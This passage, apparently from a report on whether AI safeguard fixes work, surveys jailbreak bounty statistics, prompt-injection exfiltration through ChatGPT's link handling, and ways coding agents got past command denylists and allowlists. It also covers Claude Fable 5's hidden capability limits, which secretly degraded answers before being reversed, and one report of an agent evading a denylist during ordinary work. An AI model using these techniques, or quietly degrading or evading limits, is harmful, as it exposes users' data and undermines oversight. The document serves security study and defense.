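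*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited the use of separate classifiers for the prompt and the response. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a long text, and had the model reassemble the request. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that could not see the question.

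The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It took 50% more compute to run, so they added a first classifier that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity that takes almost no extra compute. A second layer is worthwhile when it makes different mistakes from the first, and the mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

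Paid testers attacked each version. A break counted as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
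| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version's break rate is about a quarter of the first version's, but that rate is based on a single break. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four breaks on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The evidence for the redesign as a whole is stronger, because testers broke the three newer versions eight times in 993,000 attempts, when the first version's rate would have produced about 19 breaks. But the versions guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through, so the classifiers may not account for all of the difference.

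The time needed for a successful jailbreak did not rise steadily from version to version. Four jailbreaks of the first version answered all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours of work. The only such jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The one high-risk break of the final version took 30 hours, but testers spent about 1,736 hours on that version in total, including unsuccessful searches.

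Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the 2026 paper. Testers have found none for the final version, but the earlier result suggests that this may depend on who has tried.

The redesign reduced the added computation much more clearly than it reduced refusals. Anthropic says the final version adds about 1 percent to computation and describes its refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 figure from 2025. In the table, the version with separate classifiers refused 0.073 percent. The final version's rate is about a third lower than that, but slightly higher than the rates of the two versions before it.

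Despite these uncertainties, the record is good evidence that a partial mitigation can improve without further inconveniencing legitimate users. Successful attacks became rarer, refusals did not rise above the first version's level, and the product remained usable. It is harder to say whether total harm fell, because the testers attacked only one company's models.

### What it costs to break different companies' models

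Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) gave several companies' models the same test in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's estimated prices. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The researchers tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and computer security.

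The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on over three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. An attack that works on three quarters of requests would pass this screening about 97 percent of the time. Attacks that passed were tested on 24 more requests and then on the full set.

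| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

An expert's choices made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6 percent of the random ones. But the expert succeeded mostly in the same domains where random attacks did well. A developer could therefore use cheap random testing to find out which domains need work, though it would not show how successful a skilled attacker could be.

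The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound for this search method, because 1,000 random attacks could all fail even if about three in 1,000 such attacks work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and that nobody would pay these prices on a market. The test left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

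The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Their automated graders counted a failed attack as a success in only 2.3 percent of cases, but missed 23.6 percent of real successes overall and a third in biology. If the graders missed biology successes evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67 percent and fall short of the threshold. The misses can't have been completely even, because some attacks on an older Grok model did reach the threshold in biology. Still, a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence than it looks.

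Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on the older model, Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks or more. Its total under random search also rose. Timm and colleagues don't know what SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, changed, so they can't attribute the result to a particular fix. But a narrow fix would produce this pattern, making it harder to get help with a pathogen but no harder to get help with explosives.

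### An old jailbreak that still worked

At least one model was still vulnerable to an exact jailbreak prompt in circulation. FAR.AI's testers had expected developers to patch such prompts, so they adapted published techniques. But in *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unaltered on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for every harmful request they tested. The attack took about 15 minutes of effort and required only the ability to send the model a message.

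V4-Pro refused all the harmful requests when they were made directly, without a jailbreak, so a developer who tested only direct requests would have found no failures. Two attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes to develop, each worked 99.6 percent of the time, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues conclude that any safety updates between the two models failed to address a publicly known weakness. Resisting old attacks is weak evidence that a model is secure, but replaying them is an easy way to catch weaknesses that recur. Failing to fix a known weakness also matters more for an open-weight model like V4-Pro, because DeepSeek can't patch the copies people have downloaded.

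### Competitions with millions of attempts

Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in which people attack AI models for prizes, records enough breaks to avoid the problem of small numbers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. In the challenge of November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8 percent per attempt. The rate ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

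Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. An average rate per attempt therefore describes neither the typical participant, who never succeeded, nor the skilled minority who did. If a fix stopped every participant with only one or two successes but none of the most productive ones, the number of successful attackers could fall a great deal, but the overall rate would hardly change. A record that reports only breaks per attempt would not show that benefit.

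Gray Swan also uses attacks from the competitions in its benchmarks, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, single attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 percent of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7 and 6.2 percent. These figures allow a fair comparison of models on the same attacks, but they are less useful for judging particular fixes because successive models differ in many ways.

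### Fixes that testers confirmed, and fixes they could not

Clearer evidence comes from testers who attack a product, wait for the repair and attack again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes such a cycle between May and August 2025. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened the protections, and AISI tried again. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain classifiers, while others exposed settings that let harmful text in or out unchecked.

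According to OpenAI, AISI thought the protections became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off many automatic warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker using the same methods would probably have been banned before finishing. The earlier arithmetic supports this combination of fixes and monitoring, though it would be less effective against an attacker who could spread the search over many accounts.

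According to the same announcement, CAISI also found two ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking of the agent, which let its staff control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but its account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI. The fix may well have fully repaired the two software flaws, but the agent could still be open to hijacking by other means.

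Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI updated its protections, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so there is no independent result showing whether the repair worked.

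FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, in the week of June 29, 2026, and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. The difference from AISI's result might come from OpenAI's update or from the test methods, since AISI's testers could learn from the model's replies, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, six hours comes to $1,200, far below the five-figure sums that the leaderboard suggests for the strongest models. The price of one attack method therefore shouldn't be used as the price of breaking the product.

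In the next model, GPT-5.6, fixes may have held, but the wider weakness persisted. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report, AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, yet a few skilled people still found some.

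OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. The company also runs regression tests, which retry jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they still fail. DeepSeek's experience shows why that is worth doing. But these tests can't measure how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new jailbreak, and OpenAI chose both the attacks and the standard for success.

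### Who takes part and what goes uncounted

The people in these records chose to take part, most of them for prizes or as paid testers. Some were probably more skilled than a typical criminal. Others may have stopped once they had earned a reward. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their own programme, which paid for answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

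Many records also omit the total number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent before its launch, and that 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. That is a success rate of 15 percent per submission, but people tend to submit their best work, and they could have abandoned anywhere from a few to hundreds of attempts for each one they submitted. Researchers would need that number to tell whether a later fix had made attacks harder.

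Programme rules can also hide failures. OpenAI's bug bounty for agents accepts a report of hijacking only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule excludes flukes and makes fixes easier to check. But a fix that cut an attack's success rate from 60 to 10 percent would take the attack out of the programme's scope, even though someone who sent the same malicious email to 1,000 people could still hijack about 100 of their agents.

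### The dispute over secrecy

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager who has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, argue that the public sees too little of this evidence. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, both companies required participants to sign confidentiality agreements with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks that the company had already fixed.

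An outside researcher who retests a fix under such terms can't publish the result without the company's consent, and may also be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

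Developers also grade the severity of the reports they receive, often by unpublished standards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to understate it, since a confirmed universal jailbreak is bad publicity and a written record of known risks could help someone suing the company. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that no agreed framework existed for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so one company may treat as minor a jailbreak that another would put in its most serious category.

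Secrecy does have a safety purpose. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has closed it, anyone can use it, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some confidentiality is necessary. Sharma and colleagues left out details of their classifiers to protect the system. Timm and colleagues removed the working methods from their report but offered the full version to governments, developers and established researchers. Google gives a different reason for not running a jailbreak disclosure programme, saying that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines to fix and don't suit a system built for quick repairs.

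Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The rapid-response experiment by Peng and colleagues supports this claim for variants of a known strategy but provided little evidence about new ones. Google's reason is also a better argument against promising a quick repair than against accepting reports, since a company can't begin long-term work on a weakness it doesn't know about.

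Much of the disagreement concerns prompts and harmful answers, which don't need to be published to show whether fixes work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the repairs took. Ordinary software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. Anthropic has moved partway on cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 by letting anyone report one without a confidentiality agreement, publish the findings after agreeing on the timing, and tell other companies. The gaps Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe in the public record are real, though Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and would probably have a place in a larger system of outside testing.

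### What a record needs to show that a fix reduced risk

A developer who wanted convincing evidence would keep the old version running and test it alongside the new one. Testers would be assigned to the two versions at random, with the same pay, time limit and access, so that a change in the testers wouldn't be mistaken for a change in the model. Graders shouldn't know which version produced an answer. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, recommends running each system with and without attacks under controlled conditions. It also recommends checking the automated grader separately for each type of attack, because an overall accuracy figure can hide a type that the grader nearly always misses.

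The testers would spend most of their time looking for new attacks rather than replaying the reported one or its variants. They would log every attempt and every hour, successful or not, and record how useful the answers were. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguising attacks on hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. A fix that forces attackers to use the disguise that lowers accuracy more is therefore of some value, even if they still get an answer.

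When breaks are rare, it takes many attempts to detect whether a fix reduced them. At the break rate of the original Constitutional Classifiers, a tester would need roughly 2.6 million attempts on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fix that halved the rate. Testers would get a result sooner by measuring milder outcomes that occur more often, such as the number of forbidden questions answered or the hours needed to get the first answer. But the developer would have to show separately that changes in these outcomes track changes in serious breaks.

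Tests for false positives should include many legitimate requests from the fields closest to the danger, such as chemistry or security research. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than in general traffic, and an average over all conversations would hide that difference.

Even with such a record, the effect on overall risk would depend on how many blocked attackers switched to another company's model. FAR.AI's results suggest that in July 2026, those who switched would have needed little money to succeed against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

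## Case reports: deployed fixes that were bypassed or opened a new weakness

Outside researchers also test deployed products for weaknesses, and some test again after a fix to see whether they can bypass it. They describe how a particular fix worked and what it missed, but not how often fixes fail.

### ChatGPT and the links it may open

In September 2025 the security firm Radware (2025) announced a flaw it named ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which searches the web and, if the user connects it, their email. An attacker sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions, for instance in white text on a white background. The victim did not have to open it. When the victim asked the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent read the email, looked up the victim's personal details and opened a web address on the attacker's server with those details added to the address, so the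 attacker could read them in the server's log.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, and OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the problem, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes the restriction OpenAI introduced against this kind of theft. ChatGPT could now open a URL only as it had received it, without adding anything.

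The restriction left the agent free to choose which addresses to open. An attacker could supply a large set of ready-made addresses and have the agent pass on information through its choices. Picking one address out of n conveys log₂ n bits, so the agent can convey six bits by choosing among 64 addresses, without altering any of them. Radware reported this to OpenAI on September 26, eight days after announcing ShadowLeak, and says an improved version of the attack worked every time. OpenAI fixed it on December 16, 81 days after the report.

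The first fix may still have had some value. The attack now needed many requests instead of one, which made stealing long documents slow and gave OpenAI a more unusual pattern to watch for. It is unknown whether OpenAI's monitoring would have noticed that pattern.

A second restriction failed in a similar way. ChatGPT can store facts about a user in a memory that carries over between chats. OpenAI had stopped it from using this memory in any chat that had already used a connector, a link to an outside service such as Gmail. Radware found that a chat could still read the memory first and use a connector afterwards. If the user shared a file containing planted instructions, ChatGPT could save an instruction to fetch the attacker's email and follow what it said before answering anything else, so the theft could continue in later chats. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led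 ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

Both restrictions blocked the steps of a known attack, but private data could still reach a stranger by other steps. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a broader rule. An agent may open an address automatically only if that exact address is already in an independent index of the public web, built without access to anyone's conversations. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to continue. An address newly built from a victim's private details would not be in the index. The post came six weeks after the December repair but doesn't mention Radware, so the rule and the repair may be separate measures.

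OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites but decided that this was not enough. A trusted site can forward a visitor to an untrusted one, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people might click through them without thinking. OpenAI says its own rule covers only data leaking through the address itself, so a page that passes the check can still contain false information or hostile instructions. The rule makes such leaks harder but doesn't rule them out, because a choice among public addresses can in principle carry information too.

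In 2026 Check Point Research described a way for data to leave ChatGPT without links, through a hidden channel out of the environment where it runs code. The attack required more of the victim than ShadowLeak did, because the victim first had to enter a malicious prompt. The link restrictions would have helped if they forced attackers to switch to this route, but the evidence here comes from researchers at different firms, not from attackers who switched.

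A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the firm had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak. This is weak reassurance, because the theft took place on OpenAI's servers and, by Radware's account, left no trace on the customer's network. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Record that the company was continually improving its safeguards and welcomed such research. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it gains from publicity about their flaws, but testers at Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's reports, reproduced the second attack.

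### Coding agents: from forbidden commands to permitted ones

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Approving every command is tedious, so Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, offered a mode that ran commands automatically unless they were on the user's denylist, a list of forbidden commands. Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025) describes four ways around the list. For example, the agent could encode a forbidden command, put it in a script and run the script, or add punctuation that the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, ignores. Because there is no limit to how much of this punctuation can be added, no denylist can include every version of a forbidden command.

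Cursor first replied that users could have forbidden more commands. It later told Backslash Security that it would withdraw the feature, and users were left with the alternative, an allowlist of commands that may run without approval. Researchers then found ways past that as well:

| Published | What got past the list | Cursor's repair | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Forbidden commands in altered form | Withdrew the denylist | 1.3 |
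| August 2025 | An unlisted command nested inside a permitted one | Blocked that notation | 1.3 |
| November 2025 | The same, in another notation | Blocked that notation | 2.0 |
| January 2026 | Built-in commands that change what permitted ones do | Required approval for any command it can't classify | 2.3 |

A denylist lets through any command its author didn't foresee. An allowlist holds unforeseen commands for approval, so an attacker has to exploit a command already on the list. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a 2026 survey of eleven open-source agents, includes a rare direct comparison, in which the agent Cline let through 8 of 13 test attacks with only a denylist and 2 of the same 13 when it also used an allowlist.

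An allowlist can fail because the agent misjudges which command a line of text will run. *Cursor bypasses its allow list to execute arbitrary commands* (GCVE, 2025) and *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (HiddenLayer, 2025) each describe a flaw of this kind. HiddenLayer, a security firm, waited more than three months for the second flaw to be fixed.

A permitted command can also be dangerous in itself, because many common programming tools have options that start other programs. A tool for running tests, for example, may let the user choose which program launches the tests. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes using such options to run unauthorised code through three popular agents, each with a single prompt. (RCE stands for remote code execution, or running one's own code on somebody else's machine.) Blocking all options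 would make the tools useless, and checking them individually requires understanding hundreds.

The third weakness is the environment in which a permitted command runs. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that certain commands built into the shell could run in Cursor without approval, even if the user's allowlist was empty. These commands could change hidden settings that other tools read when they start, so that a harmless-looking command the user approved would then run the attacker's code. If that command was on the allowlist, Cursor ran it without asking, so the allowlist, meant as a safeguard, let the attacker's code run without approval.

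Cursor's first repair for this flaw blocked some of the triggers Lisichkin had found but didn't fix the underlying problem. The second, released five months after the report, works like an allowlist in that any command Cursor can't classify now needs approval. Cursor also told HiddenLayer that its allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary", and recommended running the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what any command can reach. Lisichkin and Trail of Bits also prefer sandboxes.

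The default allowlist in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was at first too broad. According to GitLab's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), the agent could read a file and send its contents over the internet without asking. Anthropic fixed this, and users on standard automatic updates received the fix.

Later versions of Claude Code still allowed a set of commands that normally only read data, and used a denylist of patterns to block dangerous options. RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, found eight ways to run any command without approval. Three relied on dangerous options that Anthropic had left off the list. Another used an abbreviated option name. Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, accepts abbreviations, but the pattern matched only the full name. In two cases Claude Code read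 a line of text differently from the software that ran it, so it missed a command outside the allowed set in one and a dangerous option in the other. Anthropic replaced the denylist with a list of permitted patterns in version 1.0.93.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers attacking test machines. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), the official record of Lisichkin's flaw, includes a rating by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed exploitation as "none" on the day of publication. CISA gave the August 2025 flaw the same rating. These ratings reflect what CISA knew at the time, and a programmer may never find out that their agent has leaked a password.

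Two failures occurred in ordinary work, without an attacker. RyotaK began investigating after Claude Code ran a command that nobody had approved. *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a user's post on Cursor's forum, reports that the agent started a forbidden program by putting a setting in front of the program's name. This single report is unconfirmed, but it suggests that an agent can bypass a weak denylist while simply trying to finish its task.

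### A guard that held, with a person behind it

Adversa AI judged that ten of the eleven agents it surveyed left the path to the shell open to attack. Three of them had filters that compared a command's raw text with dangerous patterns. The shell rewrites that text before running it, so the filters were in effect checking different commands from the ones that ran. One such filter, in the agent Goose, missed 22 of 23 test attacks.

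The exception was Continue, an agent that works inside a code editor. It splits a command into parts as the shell would, and examines commands nested inside other commands. It asks for approval if shell expansion could change the meaning of any part, or if the output would go to a program that might run it. It also refuses a short list of destructive commands regardless of the user's settings. None of 21 attempted bypasses ran without permission. In a live test using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 malicious commands.

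Adversa AI then repeated the live test in an automatic mode that skips the approval step. Of the 24 commands, 18 ran or would have run, and Continue blocked the other six. Most of the protection had come from asking a person to approve commands, and the test didn't measure how often a busy programmer would say no. Programmers often use automatic modes where nobody is watching, such as in systems that test each change to a program.

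Continue's success is also limited. The attacks came from five known families of shell tricks, and Adversa AI identifies some variants that the design still doesn't cover. Continue also had not repaired a disclosed flaw and then withstood a second round of attacks, which a successful fix must do. The result is best read as evidence that a command filter can stop a well-known class of attack if it interprets commands as the shell does and prompts the user when it can't tell whether a command is safe.

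### Weaknesses that the safeguard adds

Even a safeguard that works as designed can raise risk if people rely on it too much. Adversa AI argues that teams feel safe switching off human approval because of command filters. Backslash Security similarly holds that a false promise of security is often worse than none. Neither firm measured how many users behave this way, but the effect could be large. Suppose a programmer who reads every command catches 80 percent of malicious ones, and a filter catches 50 percent. Adding the filter cuts the share that gets through from 20 to 10 percent if the programmer keeps reading and the two fail independently, but raises it to 50 percent if the programmer stops reading.

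Someone can also set off a filter on purpose to stop a service from working. For example, an insurer might use a model to sort claims, with a filter that ends any conversation that appears to be about making weapons. A claimant could stop the model from processing a document by hiding a paragraph about explosives in it. This is easier than hijacking the model, because the text only has to look dangerous. A filter with a wide safety margin, like the one on Claude Fable 5, would be even easier to set off. The harm depends on what the system does when the model gives no answer. If the insurer sends the claim to a person, it loses a few minutes. But if a program that scans software for malicious code treats a blocked scan as a pass, an attacker could get malicious code through by adding text that sets off the filter.

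A related problem can arise when a developer routes suspicious requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, so that legitimate users still get some help. An attacker could then trigger the filter deliberately to reach the weaker model. This often helps a jailbreaker little, since the weaker model has less knowledge. It may be more useful to someone who plants instructions in a web page, because the weaker model can have the same access to the user's email and be easier to hijack. The developer would need to test the fallback model's resistance to prompt injection separately. Like the insurer example, this attack is hypothetical, and neither example indicates how common such attacks are.

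There is better evidence that refusals give away information. The experiments by McKenzie and colleagues exploited the fact that an attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request. A refusal can also reveal something about the material in the request. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (October 2026) presents this as an opportunity for defenders, who can treat a refusal as a sign of a problem to investigate. If a model helps with nine files of a program and refuses to help with the tenth, the tenth may contain the exploitable flaw. An attacker with the same files could draw the same conclusion from the refusal, even though the safeguard had correctly withheld the details.

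### What software patch histories add

Published cases exaggerate how often fixes fail. Suppose developers release 100 fixes and researchers get past eight of them. If public reports cover all eight bypasses but only two of the fixes that held, a reader would see a failure rate of 80 percent instead of 8 percent. Developers also repair many weaknesses that outsiders never hear about. OpenAI, for example, uses automated attackers to find flaws in its browser agent and patches them before anyone exploits them, and few of those repairs become case reports.

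In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 open-source projects used to build or run language models. Fixes were available for 300 of them (56.7 percent). The researchers read the code changes and related discussions and found that 24 of the 300 fixes (8 percent) were ineffective. Those 24 led to 34 further vulnerabilities.

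The failed fixes in LlamaIndex and MLflow resemble the ones in Cursor and Claude Code. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, ran code that a model had written in response to a user's request, so an attacker could take over the machine with a malicious request. Its developers blocked code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in names, but attackers could do the same damage without underscores. In MLflow, which keeps track of machine-learning experiments, an attacker could delete files outside the permitted folder by encoding a file path to hide where it led. The repaired version decoded paths more than once, so an attacker could still hide the path by encoding it an extra time.

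The other 276 fixes include successes that case reports leave out, but they are only "not known to be ineffective". Nobody may have tried to bypass some of them, and those released shortly before October 2024 had little time to fail. A determined attacker could therefore probably bypass more than 8 percent of the fixes.

The 8 percent failure rate also applies mainly to ordinary software. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and found only 41 where an attack requires a language model to take part. Most of the rest were familiar errors, such as mishandled file paths, which programmers know how to repair completely. The failure rate for such fixes doesn't carry over to jailbreaks or prompt injections, for which developers have no complete repair. Only one of the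 24 failed fixes that Wang and colleagues found concerned a failure to check a model's output, and it led to four further vulnerabilities.

The 41 flaws that depend on a model were also harder to repair, at least for AI agents. Ma and colleagues gave them to 20 combinations of repair agent and model, then tested whether each patch stopped several variants of the attack and kept the software working. On average, 72.3 percent of the patches either stopped the attack but broke the software, or kept the software working but left it open to attack. The tests replayed fixed attack text, so even a patch that passed might not stop an attacker who adapted to it.

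## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Developers rarely disclose a bypass, the fix for it and the fix's drawbacks for ordinary users. The public record on Claude Fable 5 includes some information on each. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, and Anthropic took the model offline. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

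### A weaker model for risky requests

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers). When they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

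A fallback withholds only what the stronger model does better than the weaker one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 compares the two on security tasks, with Mythos 5 standing in for Fable 5 without its safeguards:

| Task | Opus 4.8 succeeds | Mythos 5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| Find a flaw that crashes a program | 61.5% | 80.0% |
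| Use a flaw to write to a program's memory | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Build a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 8.8% | 88.4% |

The stronger model is only somewhat better at finding flaws but about ten times as likely to build the Firefox exploit. A bypass that only helps an attacker find flaws therefore gives them much less of the capability the fallback withholds than one that produces finished exploits. The block can also come late, since the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on another exploit-building test but took an average of 27 turns to do so.

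### The safety margin

Anthropic's safety margin limits what a small bypass can reach. The company wants to block dangerous and ambiguous requests about computer security, but as a margin it also blocks some that are probably benign. A user who finds wording that gets slightly past the safeguard reaches only these probably benign requests. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

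The margin helps the classifier catch requests that look only a little safer than they are. A request that looks ordinary can get past a margin of any width, unless the classifier also blocks ordinary requests. A wide margin also makes harmless jailbreaks more common, because it blocks more harmless behaviour. The number of reported jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

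In a public bug bounty before the launch, people tried about 100,000 times to jailbreak a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks. In another test before the launch, an automated attacker that could back up and retry after each block completed 5 percent of its hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 percent with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

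AISI's testers got further, and within a few hours they had a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it cautioned that these were interim results from a short test.

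### Limits that users could not see

One of Fable 5's original safeguards deliberately weakened the model's answers, without notice to users, instead of switching to Opus 4.8. It covered requests for help building leading language models, such as work on the computer systems that train them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a system-card passage that lists the possible methods, which include altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

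Researchers objected to the policy within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics included open-source developers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. One former White House adviser called the policy "secret sabotage". By June 10 the company had reversed it, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8.

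*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. The layer-by-layer attack by McKenzie and colleagues showed that this reasoning has some merit.

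But hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. A researcher wrongly flagged by the classifier gets a worse answer without knowing why, can't report the error, and may build on the bad advice. The developer then gets fewer complaints, however many false positives there are. Making the safeguard visible had a drawback too. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

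### What the Amazon researchers did

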